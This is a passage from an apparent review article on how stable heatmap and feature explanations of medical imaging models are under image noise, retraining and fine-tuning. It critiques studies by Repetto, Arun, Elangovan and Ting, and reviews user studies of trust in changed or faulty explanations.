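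When altering an image changes its gradient map, Ghorbani and colleagues say the fault usually lies in the network. They say the map "correctly captures" the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This is little help to a physician choosing where to take a biopsy, because the two maps would indicate different sites even if both were correct.

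### Ordinary noise

Most hospital images have no damage worse than poor exposure or file compression. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) included this kind of damage in a comparison of ten explanation methods, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. The team, from the University of Genoa and Ca' Foscari University of Venice, used three public datasets: 10,015 images of skin lesions, 5,856 chest X-rays of children and 109,309 retinal scans. They trained eight networks on each dataset. Four were convolutional, like CheXNet, and four were transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them. Eight of the explanation methods were for the convolutional networks and two for the transformers.

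They then lowered the contrast of the test images, compressed them as JPEG files or added speckle, a grainy noise that comes from sensors. To compare the heatmaps before and after, they used SSIM, a simple pixel-by-pixel distance and a new score that they call convolution density agreement, written ρ. To calculate ρ, they blur each map slightly by averaging over windows of 3 × 3 pixels and divide it by its total heat, so that each pixel holds a share of the whole. They then compare the two sets of shares, D₁ and D₂:

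ρ = 1 − JSD(D₁ ‖ D₂)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so identical maps have a ρ of 1. Repetto and colleagues introduced the score so that maps highlighting neighbouring pixels would count as similar, but the blur is so small that it allows for shifts of only a pixel or two. If an evenly highlighted square 20 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels on an otherwise blank map, ρ is about 0.5. If it moves by 30 pixels, ρ is 0, just as it would be if the square landed in the opposite lung.

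The table gives their skin lesion results for ResNet50, one of the convolutional networks, which had an accuracy of 0.91 on the original images. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM (SSIM / ρ) | Grad-CAM++ (SSIM / ρ) | SmoothGrad (SSIM / ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.77 |
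| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.75 |

Lower contrast is the fairest test of the explanations, because it hardly affected accuracy. Repetto and colleagues write that the explanations "change considerably", which seems too strong for the two Grad-CAM methods on this network but fits some other combinations of network and method better. Plain gradients on the same network had an SSIM of only 0.36, although their ρ was 0.82. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, accuracy stayed at 0.93 but the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps was 0.60. A slight loss of contrast can therefore change the heatmaps without affecting accuracy, depending on the network and the method.

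The results for JPEG compression and speckle are weaker evidence. Both kinds of damage made the maps change more, but they also lowered the network's accuracy by 14 and 18 percentage points. Many of its predictions must have changed, so these results don't meet Nauta and colleagues' condition that the model respond to both images in nearly the same way. The FDA researchers' synthetic mammograms come closer, because the heatmaps shifted while accuracy held.

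Everyday handling can affect predictions as well. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* measured the instability of eight networks' predictions on chest X-rays sent by phone and found scores from about 4% to 12%. For a department that receives images this way, unstable predictions are probably a more urgent problem than the heatmaps.

The chest X-ray results in the Genoa study also call for some caution. That dataset has only 624 test images. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) evaluated explanations on ten other medical datasets from the same family but left this one out because its scores varied too much. The figures for skin lesions may be more dependable, but they are less relevant to a radiologist.

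### Which methods held up

Under ordinary noise, Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method for convolutional networks by SSIM and ρ. SmoothGrad generally did better by pixel-by-pixel distance, but that measure partly depends on how much of the image a method highlights. Grad-CAM++ highlights broad areas, while SmoothGrad usually highlights scattered points. Two mostly blank maps can't be very far apart pixel by pixel, even if their few highlighted points are in different places.

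Explanations were not clearly more or less stable for transformers than for convolutional networks. Repetto and colleagues combined LibraGrad, a method for transformers, with Grad-CAM++. With JPEG compression of the skin images, LibraGrad had a ρ between 0.70 and 0.79, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for Grad-CAM++ on the convolutional networks. The other transformer method, AttnLRP, which traces the score backwards through the network, had a lower ρ than LibraGrad but usually a higher SSIM. Because the two kinds of network had different explanation methods, it is impossible to say how much of any difference comes from the network.

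The order changed when Repetto and colleagues deliberately altered images to disturb the explanations while keeping the diagnosis the same. SmoothGrad was then the most stable method overall for convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM++ lost much of its advantage. AttnLRP did best on transformers, and its maps hardly changed on retinal scans. Most other combinations were vulnerable to changes that people couldn't see. A vendor concerned about scanner settings might therefore choose a different method from a vendor concerned about tampering. Repetto and colleagues suggest that someone could tamper with images to make a model that relies on irrelevant features look medically sensible to an auditor.

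*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explainable AI in medical imaging, identifies two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (the older technique on which AttnLRP builds), as the most vulnerable to noise. Their maps changed by more than 40% under minor alterations. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used, because the same plain-gradient maps discussed above would count as badly damaged by SSIM and as fairly stable by ρ.

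### Methods that vary by themselves

In the table, SmoothGrad's SSIM is 0.62 with lower contrast, 0.61 with compression, 0.61 with speckle and 0.62 under deliberate manipulation, although the first three changes had very different effects on the network. The other convolutional networks show a similar pattern, with scores that differ much more between networks than between kinds of damage.

A likely reason is that SmoothGrad makes a new set of randomly noisy copies of the image each time it runs, so two maps of the same unaltered image would usually differ a little. If their SSIM were also around 0.62 on ResNet50, altering the images would have had almost no effect, and nearly all of the difference would come from variation between runs. This is an inference from the pattern of the numbers. Running SmoothGrad twice on the original images and comparing the maps would test it.

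SmoothGrad may be even less sensitive to changes in the image than Repetto and colleagues concluded, but it may also show a radiologist a slightly different map each time she reopens the case. A vendor could prevent this by fixing the random numbers SmoothGrad uses, which would make every map repeatable but no more accurate.

### Written reasons

Ghorbani, Zhang, Repetto and their colleagues tested heatmaps and, for the flowers, influential training images. Their figures can't be applied to the written reasons of vision-language models. These models receive a prompt as well as an image, and the prompt's wording can also change without any clinical significance. A radiologist might type "Is there pneumonia?" for one patient and "Any sign of pneumonia?" for the next, but she would expect either wording to produce the same reasons for a given image.

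A model that chooses its words at random can, like SmoothGrad, give different explanations for the same image. Suppose a tester compresses 100 radiographs and the model now names a different lobe in 12 of them. If it also names a different lobe in 11 when it reads the original files a second time, the compression has had almost no effect. If the second reading changes none, all 12 changes need a cause other than random word choice. Tests that reword the prompt need the same comparison. The tester would also have to count changes in meaning, not just wording, since swapping "right" for "left" changes one word but could send a surgeon to the wrong side.

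### Whether a clinician would notice

These bench tests confirm that explanations vary and give some idea of how much. The changes range from a few hundredths of SSIM for Grad-CAM++ on a duller photograph to a highlighted area that moves off the object entirely when someone intends that result. The tests measure the difference between the stored values of two maps, and a large difference in those values can be hard to see on a screen.

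When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise to images, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but they note that the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 1,000 are only about 2% of the total, and they can easily change places with their neighbours while the highlighted area stays where it was. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the centre of the highlighted area moved was the measure that best matched visible change.

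Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't fill this gap, because the radiologists' task was to spot altered radiographs. A clinician who doesn't notice that an image has changed might be more troubled by a large shift in the heatmap, since she would have no explanation for it. She might just as easily never compare the two heatmaps.

Both possibilities remain open because papers have mostly repeated the claim about trust as a hypothetical story. Ghorbani and colleagues described a hypothetical clinician with two nearly identical pathology images, both classified as malignant, whose heatmaps highlight different areas. They wrote that this would be "highly disconcerting". Repetto and colleagues open with almost the same scene and call it "highly concerning". Neither team showed the maps to a clinician. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* found that only 10 of the studies it analysed, or 8%, had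 involved people in validating explanations.

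## Bench tests that retrain the model or swap the explanation method

When a vendor updates an AI tool, the new version may contain a retrained network, a different explanation method or both. Researchers can imitate such an update by retraining a network or applying another explanation method to it, then comparing the heatmaps for the same images. The heatmaps differ a lot in most of these experiments. These differences are harder to interpret than those in tests that alter the image, because two separately trained networks may base the same answer on different image features.

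### Training the same network twice

Arun and colleagues published an early benchmark as a preprint in 2020 and as a journal article in 2021. They used two public sets of chest radiographs, one labelled for pneumonia and the other for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. For each disease, they trained the convolutional network InceptionV3 twice and also trained DenseNet121, which has a different design. They then used eight methods to make maps of the test images and compared the maps by SSIM.

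| Disease and comparison | Most similar maps | Least similar maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, two InceptionV3 networks | XRAI, 0.643 | SmoothGrad, 0.176 |
| Pneumothorax, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | XRAI, 0.487 | Plain gradients, 0.169 |
| Pneumonia, two InceptionV3 networks | XRAI, 0.836 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 |
| Pneumonia, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | XRAI, 0.754 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 |

For pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM scored above the lenient minimum of 0.5 after retraining, and no method did after a change of design. For pneumonia, four of the eight methods scored above 0.5 after retraining, and three did after a change of design. Elangovan and Ting describe the results across designs as "consistently low", which is true for pneumothorax but not for XRAI on pneumonia, where it scored 0.754.

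Arun and colleagues also trained networks to locate the disease directly, using outlines or boxes that experts had drawn, and measured how well two such networks agreed. The SSIM was 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia, and only XRAI on retrained pneumonia networks beat it. These scores are a demanding standard for explanation methods because two networks trained on the same outlines are likely to produce the same shape, whereas a network trained only on the labels "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" isn't taught where to look. A pneumothorax also fills little of the image, and the blank background that two outlines share raises the SSIM. Arun and colleagues recommend localization networks when the purpose is to show where the disease is. A vendor who followed that advice would get steadier marks on the screen, but the marks would be a second prediction and wouldn't explain the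 original diagnosis.

XRAI's high stability scores probably come partly from the image itself. The method divides the image into regions and adds up the heat in each, and the region borders depend on the image, regardless of what the network has learned. When Arun and colleagues randomized all of a network's weights, its XRAI maps still resembled the originals more than two different patients' maps usually resemble each other.

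All the retraining figures come from one pair of networks per disease. The spread Arun and colleagues report, such as XRAI's 0.643 ± 0.092, describes differences between images. It doesn't show how much the score would change if they trained a third network.

### The measure can decide the winner

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, an earlier short paper by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), compared the same two designs on the same pneumonia dataset. It used rank correlation instead of SSIM. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map from hottest to coldest and measures how closely the two orders match. By that measure, Grad-CAM, not XRAI, gave the most similar maps across designs.

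SmoothGrad's results vary even more. It came last after retraining on both sets of radiographs, but *Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiograms, found it the most consistent method across random training starts, with a mean correlation of 0.82. Guided Grad-CAM, one of the better methods on the radiographs, came last in that study with 0.29. The type of data may explain part of this difference. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) concludes from its own comparison that which explanation method is suitable depends strongly on the type of data.

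Another likely reason for the low score is the random noise that SmoothGrad adds to its copies of the image. Arun and colleagues were surprised to find that SmoothGrad's pneumothorax maps were more alike across two network designs than across two trainings of one design. Changing the design should affect the maps at least as much as retraining does. The result makes more sense if much of the low score comes from SmoothGrad's noise, which is present in both comparisons.

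### Stable maps of a chest tube

The gap between explanation methods is wider for transformers. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on chest radiographs pooled from four collections. At each layer, a transformer calculates how strongly every patch of the image should influence every other patch. TMME, an explanation method, multiplies these weights through all the layers to give each patch a total. Wollek and colleagues compared TMME with Grad-CAM on 1,000 maps of radiographs that showed a pneumothorax.

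The average SSIM between trainings of the same design was 0.57 for TMME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. Between different designs, it was 0.47 and 0.08. Wollek and colleagues attribute the gap to Grad-CAM reading a single layer, while TMME combines several. Grad-CAM was also designed for convolutional networks, and it scored above 0.5 on Arun and colleagues' pneumonia networks, so the 0.12 describes Grad-CAM on this kind of transformer rather than Grad-CAM in general.

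Three radiologists, all of them co-authors, then read 160 radiographs with the model's prediction, first without a map and then with one. The maps barely affected their diagnoses. Sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces they found, went from 64% to 65%, and specificity stayed at 84%. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the radiologists rated 52% of the TMME maps and 51% of the Grad-CAM maps as useful, although one method was almost five times as repeatable as the other by SSIM. When the model was wrong, they rated 45% of the TMME maps and 30% of the Grad-CAM maps as useful. The ratings show that radiologists can find a map useful even if it isn't repeatable. They don't show how radiologists would react to a map that changed after retraining, because the readers never saw maps from two trainings side by side.

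Some of the maps from both methods highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a network that learns to spot them will recognise treated patients and may miss untreated ones, who have more need of detection. If the network learns the same shortcut each time it is retrained, the maps will consistently highlight the tube. Wollek and colleagues didn't test how much of TMME's 0.57 came from tubes.

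### When the networks have different reasons

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes an experiment in which Eitel and Ritter trained the same model ten times from random starts and compared four explanation methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation gave the most consistent maps, both pixel by pixel and in the brain regions they ranked highest. According to the review, however, this experiment can't measure the robustness of an explanation method. That seems right if the ten networks came to rely on different parts of the brain.

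*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* does not study images, but its central point is that when several features carry the same information, a network's random starting values can determine which one it uses. Its researchers retrained a network called P-NET 50 times, changing only the random start. Accuracy can't show which version to believe. They argue that the importance scores from these repeats are as plausible as those P-NET's developers published, because the random start has no scientific meaning.

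Hiding part of the image could show whether a changed heatmap is misleading or reflects a real change in the network. Suppose that, for our patient with pneumonia, the old network's map highlights the lower lobe and the new network's map highlights the border of the heart. If hiding the lower lobe lowers both networks' scores equally, the new network still depends on the lobe, and the new map is misleading. If hiding it lowers only the old network's score, the update has changed what the tool relies on, and the new map correctly reflects that. SSIM can't distinguish these cases because it would be equally low in both.

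Averages over many patients are steadier than single maps. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found that 62 of the 75 studies it reviewed hadn't evaluated robustness. The others looked at explanations for whole groups of people, and all three that trained on different sources of data judged the explanations stable. In one of these, the attention maps from two datasets had a correlation of 0.59, so they shared about a third of their variation. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports even better consistency across retrained models, with "difference of means" scores of 0.001 and 0.005. But radiologists diagnose one patient at a time, and a difference between averages can be close to zero while individual maps move in opposite directions.

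### Stability as a sign of validity

The best argument for caring about retraining comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026). The study used brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and from an Alzheimer's research collection. It applied eight explanation methods to several network designs, scored the maps with seven technical measures, and compared the scores with three kinds of clinical evidence: tissue differences at each point of the brain, differences in regional brain volume, and the judgement of expert radiologists.

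Many of the usual measures had almost no correlation with any of this, and often reflected the network's design more than the quality of the explanation. One measure did well throughout: how stable the explanations stayed when the model was retrained from different random starts.

A plausible reason for the result is that every network can find the same regional brain shrinkage, while the random effects of training differ between networks, so whatever persists after retraining is more likely to be real anatomy. If that also holds for chest radiographs, SmoothGrad's 0.176 is a worse sign than one would think from Arun and colleagues' concession that maps need not match.

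The result may not hold as well for chest images. Software usually aligns brain scans so that a given structure appears in the same place for everyone, which is hard to do with chests. Shortcuts also survive retraining if they are in the training data, as the metal token was in Zech and colleagues' radiographs. And a map that ignored the network would get a perfect score, because retraining would not change it.

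In Arun and colleagues' tests, XRAI was the most stable method and best matched the experts' outlines and boxes, as the UK Biobank result would predict. But its maps changed little when the network was randomized. Such a method could locate disease fairly well while still being a poor guide to what the network used.

### Retraining on new data

Hospitals' vendors rarely retrain on exactly the same images. They add newer ones, and Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied what that does to explanations. They first worked out a limit on how far a network's learned weights can move:

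‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d / γ) + C

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after the update, d is the distance between the old and new training data, and L describes how sharply the first network reacts to small changes in its input. γ is the strength of weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights during training, and C is a small constant. Under a second limit, gradient explanations can change by at most the change in the weights times a factor for the network's curvature and size. More new data therefore allows more change, and stronger weight decay allows less. Making γ ten times larger shrinks the first term by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

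The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that large networks don't satisfy, such as a single best set of weights. Meyer and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on three tabular datasets, covering life expectancy, loans and income. They kept the random initialization the same so that only the data differed. For life expectancy, they trained one network on data from before 2012 and another on all years. The gradients changed by 0.295 on average without weight decay, but by only 0.003 with weight decay (γ = 0.01), and accuracy was similar. Part of that drop may simply reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay tends to shrink them. But the networks' lists of top features also became more stable.

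The explanation method also made a large difference. Meyer and colleagues added noise to the loan data, retrained the model, and compared each applicant's top five features before and after. With plain gradients, an average of 55% of the features stayed in the top five and pushed the decision in the same direction, and only 1% of applicants kept exactly the same five. With SmoothGrad, the figures were 94% and 90%.

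These tables have between 6 and 23 columns, while even a shrunken radiograph has 50,176 pixels, so the percentages won't apply to radiographs. The general lesson probably will, which is that a developer can choose training settings that make explanations steadier and hardly affect accuracy. Meyer and colleagues also advise fine-tuning the old network instead of starting again. In the life expectancy experiment with light weight decay, fine-tuning reduced the change in the weights from 3.50 to 1.53, but the change in the gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122.

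### The experiment behind "model–method pair"

Elangovan and Ting studied fine-tuning on chest radiographs and whether the choice of explanation method affects which network appears stable. They took three convolutional networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained them to sort radiographs into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training images), then every layer for the next ten.

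They then compared each network's heatmaps at epochs 8 and 19, using the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both points. They made the heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, marked every pixel above 20% of the maximum, and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked areas at the two epochs.

| Network | AUC at epoch 19 | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Variance between methods |
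|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.0045 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.00002 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.0046 |

The model with the most stable maps is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method.

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are closely related. Both multiply the feature maps of one layer by weights that come from gradients, but LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, while Grad-CAM++ uses one weight per map. If even such similar methods can give different results for InceptionV3, a single method is clearly not enough. However, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with LIME or another method that works by hiding regions.

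Elangovan and Ting call the result a "complete architectural reversal", which it isn't. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so of the three possible pairs of networks, only one changes order. The results for each class make the reversal look smaller still:

| Class | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 / DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 / DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.806 / 0.833 | 0.622 / 0.816 |
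| Pneumonia | 0.774 / 0.711 | 0.606 / 0.677 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 / 0.617 | 0.688 / 0.615 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 / 0.825 | 0.404 / 0.818 |
| Lung opacity | 0.767 / 0.695 | 0.725 / 0.691 |

The top-ranked model changes with the explanation method only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 ranks first on normal and COVID-19 images with every method, and InceptionV3 does so on tuberculosis and lung opacity.

The overall swap depends on how Elangovan and Ting combined the classes. They gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, counts for 53% of the average. InceptionV3's whole lead with LayerCAM comes from tuberculosis, and the other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet201. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02, which they describe as negligible in the appendix. DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ is more robust,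 at about 0.13 when every image counts equally.

The remaining finding concerns only one network, InceptionV3. Its maps changed much more during fine-tuning when Grad-CAM++ produced them, especially for COVID-19, where the IoU was 0.404 instead of 0.720. In one example image, the IoU was 0.071 instead of 0.949.

### One training run and an unfinished network

Elangovan and Ting report no repeat trainings in the main text or the appendix. Their statistical tests compare 2,430 images and give very small p-values, but these show only that the difference would probably hold for more images run through the same three trained networks. Arun and colleagues' results suggest that retraining from another random start could change the maps considerably. It is unknown whether a second InceptionV3 would also do badly with Grad-CAM++, so Elangovan and Ting's results are not enough to support a claim about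 network designs.

Elangovan and Ting also calculated the correlation between the full heatmaps at the two epochs, without marking off an area first. ResNet50V2, which ranks last by IoU, ranks first by correlation with both methods. InceptionV3, which ranks first by IoU with LayerCAM, ranks last by correlation, at 0.220. The two measures can differ when the marked area is large, because the hot spots inside it can move without affecting the IoU. The title's "model–method pair" therefore leaves out the measure, which on these figures changes the order of the networks more than the method does.

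The centre of the heat also moved, by an average of 9% to 14% of the image's diagonal. On the 224-pixel-wide radiographs, that is about 29 to 44 pixels, enough to move from the lower lung to the heart. Elangovan and Ting still take a shift of this size to mean that the networks kept using the same anatomy.

No clinician would use the epoch 8 network. Its inner layers had been trained only on everyday photographs, and only its final layer had been trained on radiographs. Its explanations ought to change once the other layers are trained on radiographs too. InceptionV3 also improved far more than DenseNet201 between the two points. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose from 0.935 to 0.941. Keeping only correctly classified images rules out changes in the answer, but an explanation can still change because the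 basis for the answer has improved. Comparing two finished versions of a product would be closer to what a radiology department experiences after an update.

### A score that rewards being equally bad

Elangovan and Ting propose that benchmarks penalise models whose stability depends on the method. Their penalty is the variance of a model's stability scores:

σ² = (1/n) Σₐ (Sₐ − S̄)²

Here Sₐ is the model's stability with method a, S̄ is its average over all methods, and n is the number of methods. With two methods, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores. For InceptionV3, the gap is 0.777 − 0.643 = 0.134, so the variance is 0.067², or about 0.0045. For DenseNet201, the gap is 0.009 and the variance is about 0.00002.

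A model with an IoU of 0.10 under both methods would have a variance of zero, the best possible score, even though its heatmaps changed almost completely during fine-tuning. ResNet50V2 would score better if its LayerCAM maps had been as unstable as its Grad-CAM++ maps.

Elangovan and Ting partly address this with a combined score, the average stability minus the variance, with an adjustable weight on each. With equal weights, they report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3, but the numbers in their table reverse that ranking. DenseNet201's average is 0.6945, and subtracting its variance of 0.00002 hardly changes it. InceptionV3's average is 0.710, and subtracting its variance of 0.0045 leaves about 0.706. Because squaring makes small gaps tiny, the variance would need about three and a half times the weight of the average before DenseNet201 scored higher. Their advice to prefer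 DenseNet201 when explanations matter therefore depends on how heavily one penalises the gap.

### Comparing the maps themselves

None of these scores compares the LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of the same image. If LayerCAM highlighted the left lung at both epochs and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the right lung at both, each method would have an IoU of 1 and the variance would be zero, even though a radiologist would see that the two maps disagreed completely. DenseNet201's near-identical scores show that its maps changed by similar amounts with the two methods, but not whether those maps ever agreed.

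Medical imaging researchers have studied agreement between explanation methods less than stability under retraining. The neuroimaging review that describes Eitel and Ritter's experiment also reports a study in which researchers compared methods by averaging the maps for each class of patients and measuring the distance between methods. Two gradient-based methods gave similar results, while a method that covers up one brain area at a time differed from all the others. The researchers advised against trusting any single map.

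Elangovan and Ting attribute their 84% figure for conflicts between explanation methods to "a large practitioner study", but in that study Krishna and colleagues interviewed only 25 data scientists. Even if those 25 had been a random sample of the profession, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 95%.

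## Experiments with lay users whose explanations changed or were faulty

Retraining a network can change its heatmaps while its answers stay the same, but bench tests don't show whether users would mind. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) measured people's trust in an AI before and after its explanations changed in this way. The participants judged mushrooms and loans rather than radiographs, but the design tests whether such changes affect trust about as directly as a study of lay users can.

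### An update that changed only the reasons

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the mushroom experiment, 361 workers remained after inattentive ones were excluded. Each judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, using profiles that listed five features such as cap texture and gill spacing. For each profile, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer.

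The first 15 profiles followed three simple patterns so that participants could learn how the AI worked. For example, it classified mushrooms with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills as poisonous and listed those two features as the reasons. Wang and Yin then announced an update, handed out a questionnaire and made everyone wait ten seconds so that the update would seem real. They randomly assigned each participant one of three updated models, which made the same predictions for the same 15 new profiles but explained them differently. One model gave the two reasons the old model would have given, another usually kept one of the two, and the third usually kept neither. The three models scored 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 on Krishna and colleagues' feature-agreement measure.

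Few people know much about poisonous mushrooms, so participants could notice that the reasons had changed but could hardly judge whether the new ones were better. Most people do have some idea of who fails to repay a loan. In a pilot study, 184 workers rated income, credit score and loan size as the most relevant features, and the borrower's state and two calendar months as the least relevant. Wang and Yin used these ratings to design two kinds of update. For 394 participants, the update replaced odd reasons, such as an address in California and a first credit account opened in August, with sensible ones. For another 412, it replaced sensible reasons with odd ones. The groups with the largest change had agreement scores of 0.07 and 0.03, so nearly all their reasons were new.

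### Stated trust moved both ways

The table compares the participants whose reasons changed most with those whose reasons stayed the same. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Change in stated trust | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, odd reasons become sensible | +0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | +0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) |
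| Loans, sensible reasons become odd | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |

The intervals for the effects on trust just include zero. But among people who correctly answered all three questions about the old AI's patterns, the effects were about twice as large, at +0.523 and −0.521, and clearly different from zero.

In the loan experiments, replacing almost every reason raised trust when the new reasons made more sense and lowered it by about the same amount when they made less sense. If instability itself reduced trust, trust should have fallen in both loan experiments, and probably in the mushroom experiment too.

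Wang and Yin found no reliable change in how often people followed the AI, measured as the share of final answers that matched its prediction, in any of the three experiments. The intervals around their other estimates extend about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the experiments could have missed a small effect. A stricter measure, how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, had correlations of only 0.63 to 0.69 with the share of matching answers. The two measures share less than half their variation, so a null result on one is weaker evidence about the other than it may seem.

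Some participants may not have noticed the change. As a group, those whose reasons went from sensible to odd didn't reliably report a larger change than those whose reasons stayed the same; only the ones who had understood the old patterns did.

### From noticing a change to trusting the AI

To find out how the changes affected trust, Wang and Yin used path analysis, which fits a chain of regressions from one measured quantity to the next. They included only people who had understood the old AI's patterns, which left 98 in the mushroom experiment and 112 and 120 in the two loan experiments.

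Participants whose explanations had changed more were more likely to say that the updated AI used very different features. The more change they noticed, the more accurate they thought the updated AI was, even though every group saw the same predictions and nobody learned which were right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements, since new versions of products are usually advertised as improvements, and judge the size of the improvement by how much has changed.

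In the loan experiments, noticing the change also affected how well people thought the AI's reasons fit their own knowledge. Perceived fit rose or fell depending on the experiment. When it fell, people also thought the AI had become less accurate, but when it rose, they did not reliably rate the AI as more accurate. Perceived accuracy and fit both affected stated trust and satisfaction, and fit had the larger effect. People who perceived a better fit also followed the AI more often, though the groups did not differ overall in how often they followed it.

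A vendor's update could move the red patch on our patient's radiograph from the shoulder to the opacity in the lower lobe. If radiologists react as the loan participants did, they will trust the tool more after that change and less after the reverse. The IoU between the old and new heatmaps is the same in both cases, so a stability score could not predict whether trust would rise or fall, though a plausibility score might.

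An earlier study, *How do I fool you?* (2019), fits this reading. Domain experts each saw one of several explanations of the same model and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender, and experts tended to trust it when the explanation omitted those features and distrust it when the explanation included them. The content of the explanation affected their answers, although none of them saw it change.

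The path analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Wang and Yin assigned the explanations at random but not people's perceptions of them. Anyone who liked the updated AI may have rated it higher on everything. In the mushroom results, the groups did not differ in trust, although according to the chain, people who noticed a change should have trusted the AI more. Wang and Yin think some opposing effect may have cancelled the gain. They don't identify it, but a dislike of inconsistency is an obvious candidate, and before the experiment they had considered that broken expectations might make people uneasy. Instability may therefore have reduced trust, with people's faith in updates offsetting the loss.

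### Heatmaps on the wrong part of the picture

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested heatmaps instead of lists of features, and made some of the heatmaps plainly wrong. They asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some guessed alone, some saw a neural network's estimate, and others saw the estimate with a heatmap. Each group had about 83 people, and each person guessed ten ages.

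Chu and colleagues used three kinds of heatmap, all shown with estimates from the same network. The genuine ones came from that network and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines of the face. The spurious ones came from a second network, which they had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so these heatmaps often highlighted the background. The random ones put a cluster of red spots near the edge of the picture, regardless of the face.

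Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the AI's estimate, so a smaller distance means more trust. Without a heatmap, the distance was 3.7 years. Genuine heatmaps reduced it by 0.4 years (95% interval for the change, −1.1 to 0.4). Spurious and random heatmaps each increased it by 0.5 years (−0.4 to 1.2 and −0.3 to 1.5, respectively). None of these effects was statistically significant.

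The experiment makes a large loss of trust unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one, so it does not show that faulty heatmaps have no effect on trust. The estimates are in the direction expected if faulty heatmaps reduce trust, and an increase of 1.5 years would be 40% of the starting distance.

Participants' ratings of the heatmaps differed surprisingly little. On a scale from one to seven for how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, the genuine ones averaged 5.37, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some participants did notice the faults. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but accepted its estimates because "the ages sound mostly correct". Babic and colleagues expected doctors to react this way, doubting the explanation but not the prediction. Trusting the prediction wasn't always wise. On photographs where human guesses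 were good and the AI's estimate was poor, seeing the estimate made people's errors 1.1 years larger than guessing alone. When a random heatmap was added, their errors were still 0.8 years larger.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that heatmaps most often had no effect on performance, and that they led people to agree with an AI even when it was wrong or uncertain. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites a study in which people followed an AI significantly more often when it gave explanations, even if the content of the explanations was random.

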